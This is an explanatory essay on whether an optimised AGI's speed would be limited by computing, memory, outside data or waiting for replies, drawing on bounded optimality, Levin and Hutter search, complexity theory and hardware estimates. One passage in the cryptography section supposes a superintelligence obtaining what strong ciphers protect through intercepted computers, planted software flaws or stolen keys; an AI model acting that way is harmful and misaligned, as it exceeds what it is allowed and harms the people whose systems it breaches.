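# How fast an optimised AGI could run, and whether computing or contact with the outside world would limit it

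## The question and the four things that can limit a mind's speed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. How fast such a machine could think depends partly on its hardware and partly on its algorithm, the procedure that the hardware carries out. A better algorithm needs fewer operations to reach the same answer, so it finishes sooner on the same chip. Suppose programmers, or the machine itself, improved the algorithm as far as possible. Thinking would still take some time, and it is not obvious what would account for it. The processor might need that time for arithmetic, or it might sit idle because data arrives too slowly. The machine might also have nothing useful to do while it waits for the result of an experiment or a reply from somebody.

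The answer matters more if thinking takes little computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, has suggested that a 286, a processor from the 1980s, might be enough for human-level thought. If anything like that is true, modern hardware has far more computing power than human-level thought needs, and something other than the processor may limit a mind's speed.

Computer engineers call a program compute-bound, or CPU-bound (after "central processing unit"), when the processor's speed determines its running time. They call it I/O-bound (after "input/output") when it spends most of its time waiting for data to go in or out.

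Participants in a forum exchange about what raw computing power can do for an AI discussed this question in the same terms. One said that more computing power will not add to the data already sampled from reality. Another agreed for humans and robots, but thought that even their ceiling might be far above human level, since the cleverest people get much more out of roughly the same sensory input than the least clever do. The second commenter thought that a system able to make its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world) could be CPU-bound (limited by computing) or I/O-bound (limited by input and output), depending on its design, and that nobody understood the problem well enough to say which. The commenter gave the example of software that takes over every badly secured security camera in the world and interprets the pictures, which would "almost certainly be CPU-bound".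 The reply was that physical reality would still be a constraint, because crawling the web very fast does not produce a breakthrough in nanomachines.

Hutter (2012) gives a more careful version in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He imagines an agent interacting with an environment and considers what happens when one or both speed up. Speeding up only the agent amounts to slowing down its environment. The agent receives less information per unit of its own time but has longer to think about what it receives. Hutter expects this to improve the agent's decisions, though he allows that there might be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. If agent and environment speed up together, their interaction stays the same, and only an outside clock would show the difference. He also raises the possibility that humans are already close to the upper bound of intelligence. In that case,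 an AGI with enormous computing power but "comparable I/O limitations" would be cleverer than people but not incomprehensible to them. He doubts this but says he cannot rule it out.

Hutter focuses mostly on how good the decisions are. How long a given piece of work takes is a narrower question that simple arithmetic can answer once we define a couple of ambiguous words.

### Latency and throughput

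"Fast" can refer to latency or throughput. Hill (2019), in *Three Other Models of Computer System Performance*, defines latency as the time it takes to do a task, and throughput as the rate at which a system completes tasks. For a machine that does one task at a time, throughput is one divided by latency. A machine that works on N tasks in parallel can have up to N times that throughput, but each task still takes just as long.

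A language model's total output can far exceed its speed in any single conversation. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it needs each token before it can compute the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, works through the figures for Nvidia's A100, a chip now several generations old. The chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, but a matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds, and a typical large model might need 200 of them in a row for each token. That comes to 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. The hardware can serve many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its total output without speeding up any single conversation.

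The figures apply to one kind of chip and one kind of model. A commenter under the post estimated that hardware dedicated to a single model could run about a million times faster than the brain, though another participant found this speculative. The first commenter added that a robot would have little use for such speed, because motors cannot move that fast and a camera cannot gather enough light for a new frame in so little time.

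Raising throughput also raises latency when requests arrive at unpredictable times. In the simplest queue that Hill discusses, when a server works at half its maximum rate, each request takes on average twice as long, including waiting, as it would with no queue. At 90 per cent, it takes ten times as long. An operator who fills a machine with copies of a mind may therefore get more thinking in total but slower thinking from each copy.

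### Two meanings of I/O

The term "I/O" is also ambiguous. In everyday computing it means traffic between the machine and everything outside it, such as keyboards, cameras, networks and people. Engineers who work on AI chips often use it for traffic between a processor and the machine's own memory. Mixing up the two meanings causes a lot of confusion about what limits AI.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, for example, describe their method as "IO-aware", where "IO" means traffic within the graphics processor and its memory. The method speeds up attention, the operation in which a language model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. The standard program writes a large table of intermediate results to the processor's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in a much faster memory on the chip, and it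 recalculates some values instead of storing them. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the recalculation raised the arithmetic by 13 per cent, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the program ran nearly six times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

That large gain came from fixing an "IO" problem that did not involve the outside world. A chip engineer who calls AI I/O-bound means that memory traffic limits its speed, not that it lacks information about the world. The two limits also have different remedies, since better programs and chips can cut memory traffic but cannot make a bacterial culture grow faster.

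It is safer to use separate terms for these limits. A system is memory-bound when its pace is set by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from its own memory. It is I/O-bound when its pace is set by its outside bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with the world. It is latency-bound when it is held up waiting for a reply. The answer to a yes-or-no question may be a single bit and still take a day to arrive, and more bandwidth would not shorten the wait.

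### Adding up the time

With the words fixed, the time *T* that a piece of thinking takes is roughly

*T* ≈ *W*/*C* + *M*/*m* + *D*/*B* + *nL*

The terms are:

- *W*/*C*, the computing time: *W* is the number of operations the work needs and *C* the number the processor performs each second.
- *M*/*m*, the memory time: *M* is the number of bytes that move to and from the system's own memory and *m* the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.
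- *D*/*B*, the transfer time: *D* is the number of bits exchanged with the world and *B* the outside bandwidth in bits per second.
- *nL*, the waiting time: *n* is the number of exchanges that must wait for a reply before the work can go on, and *L* is the length of each wait.

A plain sum is somewhat pessimistic because a processor can calculate while memory delivers the next batch of numbers and the network brings in fresh data. If computing, memory traffic and transfer overlap perfectly, together they take only as long as the longest of them, so the sum overstates their share by a factor of three at most. Hill describes this limiting case in his bottleneck analysis, where data passes through several stages in a row and the slowest stage sets the throughput. In his example, stages that can handle 9, 7, 6 and 10 gigabytes a second together deliver 6 gigabytes a second.

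Bottleneck analysis ignores latency, as Hill points out, so *nL* needs its own term. Many delays don't slow the system, because it can send other questions while it waits. By Little's law, which Hill gives, the average number of requests in progress equals their rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. If every reply takes 0.2 seconds and the system keeps 100 questions open at once, it receives 500 answers a second. If it needs each answer before it can frame the next question, it receives five a second. Only these dependent delays count towards *n*.

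*W*/*C* can also underestimate how long a job takes, because *C* is a throughput, totalled over everything that runs in parallel. Every computation has a serial depth, which is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If that chain has *s* steps and each takes time *t*, the computation takes at least *s* × *t*, however many processors are available. At the forum post's 20 milliseconds a token, a line of reasoning 10,000 tokens long takes 200 seconds, and adding a second warehouse of the same chips would not shorten it.

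The quantities also depend on one another. Dao and colleagues accepted a larger *W* to get a much smaller *M*. A mind might likewise think more so that it can query the outside world less, which would increase *W* but reduce *D* or *n*.

### Operations per bit

When does the traffic with the world take longer than the computing? When *D*/*B* is greater than *W*/*C*. Multiplying both sides by *C* and dividing by *D* turns this into

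*W*/*D* < *C*/*B*

On the left stands the number of operations that the task needs for each bit exchanged, which depends on the task and the algorithm. On the right stands the number of operations that the processor can perform in the time it takes one bit to pass, which depends on the machine. A system is I/O-bound rather than compute-bound when its task needs fewer operations per bit than *C*/*B*. (The same reasoning gives a test for memory: memory traffic takes longer than computing when *W*/*M*, the operations per byte moved, is below *C*/*m*. Engineers know *W*/*M* as arithmetic intensity.)

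Suppose an invented machine has *C* = 10¹² operations a second and *B* = 10⁶ bits a second, so *C*/*B* is a million operations per bit. Its memory bandwidth is 10¹² bytes a second. Its task needs 10¹⁴ operations, 2 × 10¹² bytes of memory traffic, 10⁷ bits from outside, and five replies that take 0.2 seconds each. The task therefore needs ten million operations per bit, ten times the threshold *C*/*B*, so computing should take ten times as long as transfer, as the top row of the table shows. Each later row keeps the improvements of the rows above it, and all times are in seconds.

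| Machine | Computing | Memory | Transfer | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 113 |
| Processor 10 times faster | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 23 |
| Processor 100 times faster | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Processor 1,000 times faster | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13.1 |
| Outside bandwidth 100 times greater as well | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth 10 times greater as well | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |

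The first tenfold gain in processor speed makes the whole job almost five times quicker. The last tenfold gain, from 100 to 1,000, saves less than one of the remaining 14 seconds, because by then the machine is I/O-bound. More outside bandwidth then shortens the job a great deal, and memory takes up the largest share of what is left. With faster memory too, most of the remaining time is spent waiting, which none of these improvements reduces.

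A better algorithm can shorten computing time as much as a faster processor can, because that time depends only on the ratio *W*/*C*. Cutting the operations a thousandfold on the original chip also reduces it to 0.1 seconds. Optimisation therefore tends to push a system towards its I/O limit, unless the improved algorithm also needs less data or fewer replies.

The two sides of the forum exchange look less opposed in these terms. Millions of cameras supply a very large *B*, which lowers *C*/*B*, and interpreting pictures takes many operations per bit, so a system that relies on camera footage could well be compute-bound. Research on nanomachines may involve few bits and many slow experiments that depend on one another. Its large term would be *nL*, which neither "CPU-bound" nor "I/O-bound" describes very well.

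### Amdahl's rule of thumb

Engineers have long compared processor speed with data rate. The computer designer Gene Amdahl held that a balanced computer needs about one bit of I/O per second for each instruction per second. In the notation above, *C*/*B* is about 1 for such a computer.

The rule came from measurements, according to Flynn (1991), whose *Amdahl's Rule*, a message to an online discussion group, reports a telephone conversation with Amdahl about its origin. Amdahl and his team had studied the work that people were running on the IBM 709 and 7090, large machines of around 1960, and found that it used roughly one bit of I/O per instruction. Two months of records from the Livermore laboratory gave 1.01 bits by day and 1.1 to 1.2 by night, though Flynn admits that he may have swapped day and night in his notes. His moral was "Know Thy Workload", which seems right, because the figure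 describes what those customers did with those computers rather than a law of nature.

The rule has held up fairly well for work that involves a lot of data. *Hadoop in Low-Power Processors* (2014) applied it to small servers running Hadoop, a system that spreads data processing over many machines, and found a figure close to one for reading and writing files, excluding network traffic. Bell, Gray and Szalay (2005), in *Petascale Computational Systems*, still considered the rule decent after forty years. For a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it requires 100 terabytes of I/O a second, which would have taken a million disks at the time.

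Some computing tasks need far more computation per byte of data than others. Bell and colleagues give the example of SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Such projects suit poorly connected machines only if the work takes at least 100,000 instructions per byte, or 12,500 per bit. Bell and colleagues also say that sending data over the internet to a distant computer is worth the cost only when the analysis takes more than 100,000 processor cycles per byte. They put most scientific computing well below 10,000 instructions per byte.

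Amdahl's number doesn't settle anything about minds, for two reasons. First, the I/O that Bell and colleagues count is mostly disk traffic, which belongs to the system's own memory in the sense used above. Second, balance depends on the task. The invented machine has a millionth of the bandwidth it should have under Amdahl's rule, yet it spends 100 of its task's 113 seconds computing. For a general intelligence, the number of operations per bit is unknown until we know how many operations a better algorithm could eliminate.

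## What a perfectly efficient algorithm would be, and the work it could not avoid

Any task requires some minimum number of operations, which even the best algorithm can't avoid. That minimum determines whether an ideal mind would spend its time computing or waiting for data. Finding it requires a definition of the best possible algorithm, and computer scientists have proposed several. Some define it as the best program that a particular machine can run, while others ignore constant factors and define it as the program that performs best on very large inputs.

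### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent takes the best possible action at every instant, given what it knows. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the problem that working out this action takes time, during which the world changes. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time first, because the search may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

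Their alternative is bounded optimality. Each program *l* that a machine *M* can run earns an average score *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) across a set of environments *E*, and a program is bounded-optimal if no other scores higher. Because the definition compares only programs that the machine can run, at least one program always meets it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, so it has about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, even if nobody can identify it.

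The best program depends on the machine's speed. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a deadline falls at random within ten seconds, and a procedure that hasn't finished by then scores nothing. One procedure takes five seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5. It beats the deadline half the time, so it scores 0.25 on average. Another takes seven seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7, but it beats the deadline only 30 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the averages become 0.375 and 0.455, so the longer procedure is now better. A bounded-optimal program may therefore use a faster processor to produce a better answer rather than just to finish sooner.

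Russell and Subramanian also simulate a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They assume that after *t* seconds of computing it reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*). With one second per letter, that is 59 per cent, and a faster processor would help a great deal. With ten seconds it is 99.99 per cent. A faster processor would then add almost nothing, because the arrival of letters limits the work. (At about six letters a minute, arriving at irregular intervals, a well-chosen sequence of recognition networks did some 7 per cent better than the best single network, on the same hardware.)

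Proving that a complicated program is exactly bounded-optimal is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian add a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some constant *k*, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. The standard is not very useful unless *k* is small.

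In one construction, an agent that doesn't know its deadline runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the deadline turns out to be *t*, the first program in the series designed for *t* or longer ends before 4*t*, so a machine four times as fast would finish it in time.

### Searching for the fastest program

Outside simple cases, bounded optimality gives no recipe for finding the best program. Leonid Levin published one in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs every possible program at once and checks their answers, giving a program *l* bits long a 2⁻ˡ share of the processor's time. If a program of that length solves the problem in time *T*, including the check, Levin search solves it in at most 2ˡ × *T*. The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the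 problem, so Levin search is asymptotically as fast as the best program. But for a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor is about 10³⁰.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gets rid of that factor. The main idea, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, is to search through proofs instead of programs. Hutter's algorithm starts from a formal statement of the problem, or from any correct program for it, however slow. Three processes then share the processor:

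- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, lists all possible proofs. It picks out those which prove that some program always gives the right answer and never takes longer than a stated time bound.
- Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates these time bounds for the input in hand, to find the program with the lowest one.
- The last, with 80 per cent, runs the most promising program found so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and changes to a better program at the next restart if one has turned up.

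For an input *x*, Hutter proves that the running time is at most

5·*t*(*x*) + *d*·*τ*(*x*) + *c*

Here *t*(*x*) is the time bound of any provably correct program, *τ*(*x*) is the time needed to calculate that bound, and *d* and *c* are constants that do not depend on *x*. On large inputs the middle term is often negligible and *c* stays fixed. The algorithm then takes at most five times as long as the fastest provably correct program, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

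The constants make this useless in practice. If the shortest proof about the fast program is *L* bits long, *c* is roughly 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × *L*². For a proof of 1,000 bits, or two lines of text, *c* is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. Hutter admits that the bounds are "tremendous" and hopes that cleverer theorem provers could reduce them. He also points out that a machine that stores the proofs it finds has to perform those *c* steps only once, however many inputs follow.

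Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. Every program that solves such a problem has a much faster alternative, which has a faster alternative of its own. If one program takes *T* steps, the next may take only about log *T* on all but a finite number of inputs. The programs grow longer as they get faster, and no procedure can generate the whole sequence. Hutter's algorithm is compatible with this result because it considers only programs that have a proof of correctness. Blum constructed his problems to prove the theorem, so it gives no reason to think that vision or planning lacks a fastest program, but it does mean that nobody can assume a perfectly efficient algorithm exists.

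A smaller difficulty is that constant factors, such as a speedup of two or ten times, depend as much on the machine as on the algorithm. On a Turing machine, the simple computer that theorists reason about, a programmer can always make a long computation several times faster by packing several symbols into one. This is equivalent to using wider hardware, and Hutter calls it cheating.

Hutter has also looked for the best program for an agent that acts in the world. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because no computer can run AIXI, he proposed a version with limits on computation time and program length, later known as AIXItl, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

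In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent AIXItl first searches for programs up to *l* bits long that have a proof that they never overestimate the reward to come. In each cycle, it runs these programs for up to *t* steps each. Every program proposes an action and estimates the reward to come, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This lets the agent justify estimates at least as high as those of any program within the same limits. But each cycle takes time proportional to 2ˡ × *t*, so for programs of 1,000 bits the agent is about 10³⁰¹ times slower than the program whose action it takes.

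Optimality is also harder to define for agents than for problem-solvers. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give two definitions and prove that no agent meets the stronger one. Some agents meet the weaker one, depending on how much they value future rewards, but the agent they construct is not computable. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects that software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so no program can be optimal on its own. He cites an earlier result that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a particular reference machine. Russell and Subramanian's definition largely avoids this objection because it specifies the machine, which also makes it the best suited to questions about speed.

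A more basic obstacle to using any of these results for a general intelligence is that much of what people use their intelligence for is poorly specified. Hutter's theorem applies only to well-specified problems, and he says it gives no help with the others.

### How much work each bit needs

None of these definitions gives the number of operations an ideal algorithm would still need. Some tasks have a simple minimum, because an algorithm must at least read everything that affects the answer. To find out whether a file contains an even number of ones, for example, a program has to read every bit, because changing any bit changes the answer. That takes *n* steps for *n* bits, or *n*/64 on a processor that handles 64 bits at a time, and keeping a running count adds very little. The task needs about one operation per bit, which is the ratio in Amdahl's rule of thumb. The invented machine can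 perform a million operations in the time one bit takes to arrive, so it would be I/O-bound and idle almost all the time, however much the program was improved.

Many useful tasks come close to this minimum. Sorting a million 64-bit numbers by comparing them takes about 20 comparisons per number, which is less than one per bit.

For other common jobs, nobody knows the minimum. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations by the school method. Hutter mentions a method that takes time proportional to *n* to the power 2.81, but its constant factor was so large that nobody used it in practice when he wrote. He adds that a method proportional to *n*² log *n* might exist. With 10,000 rows, the school method performs about 10,000 operations for each number it reads, or about 150 per bit. The hypothetical method would need about seven per number if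 its constant factor were 1. The minimum work per bit is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in language models.

Some tasks provably need much more than one operation per bit. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. For instance, some problems with an input of *n* bits can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*². The proof uses the task of reading a program's text, running the program on that text for a little under *n*³ steps, and giving the opposite of its answer. Suppose a program could do this task in *n*² steps. Given a long enough version of its own text, it would finish within the limit, and the correct answer would be the opposite of the one it gave, so no such program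 can exist.

A problem that no algorithm can solve in fewer than *n*³ steps needs *n*² operations per bit. On the hypothetical machine, it would be I/O-bound up to *n* = 1,000 and compute-bound above that. A faster processor would raise this threshold but could not eliminate it.

The hierarchy theorem's problems are artificial, but there are more natural examples. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, on boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. A few bits per square describe the position. (The proof does not cover the ordinary board, which has a fixed size.)

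Proofs like this are rare. Most researchers believe that the time needed to find the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling-salesman problem, must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of cities in the worst case, but nobody has proved it. For problems whose solutions are quick to check, which theorists call NP, the best general lower bound on circuit size is only a little over three logic gates per input bit. Mathematicians therefore cannot yet rule out special-purpose hardware that solves every such problem about as fast as the data arrive, though hardly any of them expect it to be possible.

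### Problems with long chains of steps

Some problems seem to require many steps in sequence, whatever algorithm is used. One example is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates, in which each gate feeds later ones, for a given input. A single processor can easily evaluate the gates in order, but nobody knows a general way to use more processors to avoid going through the layers one after another. The problem is P-complete, which means that a large parallel speed-up for it would give one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most theorists think no such speed-up exists.

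In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set a puzzle that relies on a similar belief. The solver starts with the number 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit number. Every squaring needs the result of the one before. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary machine.

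Yet anyone who knows the two prime factors of the 2,048-bit number can skip the years of serial work and get the answer in well under a second. Specifying those factors takes only about a thousand bits.

The physicist Charles Bennett (not the Bennett who criticised AIXI) gave a general measure of such hidden work in 1988. The logical depth of a piece of data is the time it takes to produce the data from its shortest description, or from one almost as short. A record of coin tosses is shallow because no description is much shorter than the record itself, and a program can just print it out. An almanac of the positions of the moon and planets is deeper. The laws of motion and the starting positions describe it briefly, but calculating the other positions from them takes time.

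Charles Bennett also proved that no quick and simple process can turn shallow data into deep data (the "slow growth law"). Deep data has to come from a long computation, or from something that already contains the product of one.

### Storing results instead of recomputing them

A navigator can look up a result in an almanac instead of repeating the astronomer's calculation. Computer scientists call this precomputation, and it trades memory for time. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses the example of multiplication. The computer scientist multiplied by repeated addition as a child, later memorised the one-digit table, and then used the table inside a longer method for bigger numbers.

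To multiply two eight-digit numbers using a one-digit multiplication table, a machine must look up the product of each digit in one number and each digit in the other, which takes 64 lookups, and then add the results. Larger tables let it work with blocks of digits.

| Stored table | Entries | Memory | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit by one digit | 100 | 100 bytes | 64 |
| Two by two | 10,000 | 20 kilobytes | 16 |
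| Four by four | 100 million | 400 megabytes | 4 |
| Eight by eight | 10¹⁶ | 70 petabytes | 1 |

Each time the blocks double in length, the number of lookups falls to a quarter, but the number of entries squares. The first enlargement saves 48 lookups for 20 kilobytes. The last saves three for 70 petabytes. Somebody also has to fill the largest table with 10¹⁶ products, which is worthwhile only if the machine will multiply about that many times. (Fetching an entry from a huge memory is also slower than fetching one from a small memory.)

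A table that lists the answer to every possible input soon becomes too large to build as inputs get longer. An input of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A black-and-white picture 18 pixels square has more than 300 bits. Compressing the table does not help in general. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* bits needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, nearly as large as the table. The functions that matter to people are much more regular, but an algorithm has to do some work to exploit that regularity. Michael Timothy Bennett remarks that a lookup table can predict accurately once it contains every case, and he locates intelligence instead in the ability to adapt to unfamiliar cases.

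Hutter proved a related theorem that the asymptotically fastest provable program is also among the shortest. Making a program longer, for instance by adding a table, saves at most a fixed number of steps, though a mind with a deadline may still care a great deal about those steps. The most useful things to store are partial results that apply to many cases, such as the one-digit table, which works for numbers of any length.

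### Does inference need a minimum number of steps?

The forum post calls such partial results abstractions and argues that intelligence consists largely of them. It disputes the idea that a superintelligence could work out deep truths almost at once from almost nothing, such as the theory of gravity from a few pictures of a falling apple. Even if the pictures contained enough information, extracting the theory would take some minimum number of steps. A system could skip steps only if it already had their results, which must have come from earlier work by the system itself, its designers or evolution. The post concludes that training an intelligent system will always be slow and require a lot of data.

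The central claim is sound, and Charles Bennett's slow growth law gives a precise version of it. The conclusion about slowness does not follow, because nobody has counted the steps. The author concedes that the minimum number of steps might be quite small and, in a footnote, that discovering gravity might take time merely proportional to the amount of data, though probably with a large constant. A chain of a billion steps takes one second if each step takes a nanosecond. A commenter on the post similarly notes that multiplication has theoretical speed limits too, but would not bet on all of humanity against a ZX81, an old home computer, in a multiplication contest.

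The author also says that a system must build its inferences sequentially. That is true when one inference depends on another, as exponentiation depends on multiplication, but a machine can draw independent inferences at the same time. Commenters on the post discussed AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, go and shogi from the rules alone. One thought an afternoon of training was neither slow nor narrow. The author replied to a similar point that several million games are a lot of processing.

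DeepMind's published figures fit both views. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of chips at once. In that time its neural network went through 700,000 updates, one after another, or about 20 a second. The total work was enormous, but the sequence of updates was short enough to finish in nine hours. Hardly any data came from outside, since the rules of chess fill only a page or two, so I/O hardly limited the speed of training.

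### Approximate answers to typical problems

Others have used complexity theory to argue that AI will stay weak. The technologist Ramez Naam holds that the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size, so each increase in computing power helps less. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that the theory's theorems concern exact solutions, worst cases and fully general methods, and ignore constant factors. An agent in the real world can usually accept a good approximation, use a method that is fast on typical inputs, exploit whatever is special about its own data, or run better code on better chips.

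The travelling-salesman problem shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. Branwen notes that researchers have solved problems with as many as 85,900 cities exactly. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible by 2007. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses the problem as an example of an answer that is present in the data but out of reach, claiming that an exact solution for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe will last. That is true of a program that tries every route, since 200 cities allow about 10³⁷² of them, but not of the best methods.

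The work per bit depends heavily on how good the route has to be. The exact solution for 85,900 cities took more than 136 years of processor time, or about 10¹⁹ processor cycles. The positions of the cities amount to three or four million bits, so the solution took trillions of cycles per bit. A program can instead draw a winding curve that fills the whole map and visit the cities in the order the curve meets them. For randomly scattered cities, this route is typically about 25 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and finding it takes little more work than sorting a list. The same data can therefore leave a machine I/O-bound or compute-bound, depending on whether the longer route is good enough.

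Branwen also quotes results for automated planning, which is intractable in the worst case. One planner solved a problem with almost a million possible actions, which translated into 70 million logical clauses. Not counting the translation, it found a plan in 14.5 seconds, or about 200 nanoseconds per clause, without backtracking. The problem was an extreme case and evidently easy for its size, but a formal difficulty rating would not have shown that.

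Branwen's reply succeeds against the claim that complexity theory keeps AI weak. It also matters for speed, because an approximation, like any other saving of operations, moves a system towards its I/O limit. Engineers can move it further by redefining the problem so that more or better data saves computing. Branwen mentions self-driving cars that use lidar (laser distance measurement) to make up for poorer vision, and warehouses that put barcodes on the floor so that robots know where they are.

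Competition, however, gives companies a reason to compute more. A shipping company with thin profit margins gains a lot from routes that are 1 or 2 per cent shorter, and Branwen notes that the last fraction of a percentage point can take an enormous amount of computation. A company with spare processors will use them to look for that improvement, much as Russell and Subramanian's agent chooses the longer procedure when its machine gets faster. Such a system is compute-bound because its owner finds the extra computation worthwhile, even though it could produce a rough answer almost as soon as the data arrived.

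The reply works least well for cryptography. Designers choose ciphers so that almost every key is hard to find and a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt anything. Finding a 128-bit key by trial takes about 10³⁸ attempts on average. *10 quick takes about AGI* otherwise dismisses complexity theory as a practical bound on AI, but it expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence. It doubts that this would protect anyone, because the machine could get what it wants in some other way. Branwen's account of the American National Security Agency gives examples, including intercepted computers, hidden flaws in software, and stolen keys, which let a thief copy 128 bits instead of making 10³⁸ attempts.

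### Which tasks could keep up with their data

The table below compares several of these tasks on the invented machine, whose threshold is a million operations per bit. The figures in every row but the first describe known methods, and an ideal algorithm might need less.

| Task | Operations per bit | What limits the invented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding whether a file has an even number of ones | About 1 | Data |
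| Multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows, school method | About 150 | Data |
| Rivest's puzzle | 40 billion squarings | Computing |
| Exact shortest route through 85,900 cities | Trillions | Computing |
| Finding a 128-bit key by trial | 10³⁶ attempts | Computing |

An ideal algorithm could be I/O-bound on tasks that involve a lot of data but little computation on each piece. Searching records, watching for a change and adding up figures are clear cases. Recognising objects or finding a decent route could also be I/O-bound if approximate answers are good enough and the system has already stored the patterns it needs. The work in all these tasks grows roughly in proportion to the data, so a fast enough processor can keep up however much data there is.

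Other tasks take little data to state but a lot of computation to solve. They include learning a game from its rules, breaking a cipher, simulating a physical system over a long period and, probably, proving hard theorems. If the minimum work grows faster than the data, large enough cases are compute-bound on any machine. If the steps must also be done one after another, the comparison with *C*/*B* makes the machine look more I/O-bound than it is, because *C* includes processors that cannot help.

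A general intelligence would face both kinds of task, often within the same hour. Its overall limit depends on the mix of the two and on how much computing ordinary thought takes. We can't derive that amount from any theorem, and the best evidence for it comes from brains and existing AI systems.

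## How little hardware human-level thought could need

Estimates of the computing power that human-level thought requires differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion. The lowest is Yudkowsky's, from an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021. Ngo asked how much more performance better algorithms could get from existing hardware, and mentioned an OpenAI analysis in which the computing needed for the same result fell 44-fold in seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, a processor Intel introduced in 1982. He added that it might have less fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". He expected less of human programmers, but wouldn't be surprised if the best they could eventually do was run AGI on a home computer from 1995. He didn't know whether they would need a hundred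 years or a thousand to get fairly close to that.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for either claim, and Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knows of no written justification. The closest thing to a justification in the conversation is a general remark that switching to an algorithm that does different things often gains far more than making a fixed algorithm more efficient. The travelling-salesman problem shows how large the gain from switching can be, but nobody has demonstrated a gain of that size for general intelligence.

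### Can a 286 see?

The main objection is that a 286 is too slow to process video from a camera. A black-and-white feed of 320 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second delivers 2.3 million pixels a second. Intel's fastest 286 runs at 12.5 million cycles a second and takes seven cycles to add a number from memory, so it can do about 1.8 million such additions a second, too few even to add up the pixels, let alone recognise anything in them. At one byte per pixel, its *C*/*B* is about a tenth of an operation per bit, which would make it compute-bound on nearly any task that used the whole picture.

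One critic considered the example of catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away, and assumed that three frames are enough to calculate its path. A simple filter that helps to find the ball needs nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, which take about 180 ticks. At that rate, one frame takes 1.1 seconds and three take 3.3 seconds, by which time the ball has landed. The person defending Yudkowsky in that exchange conceded.

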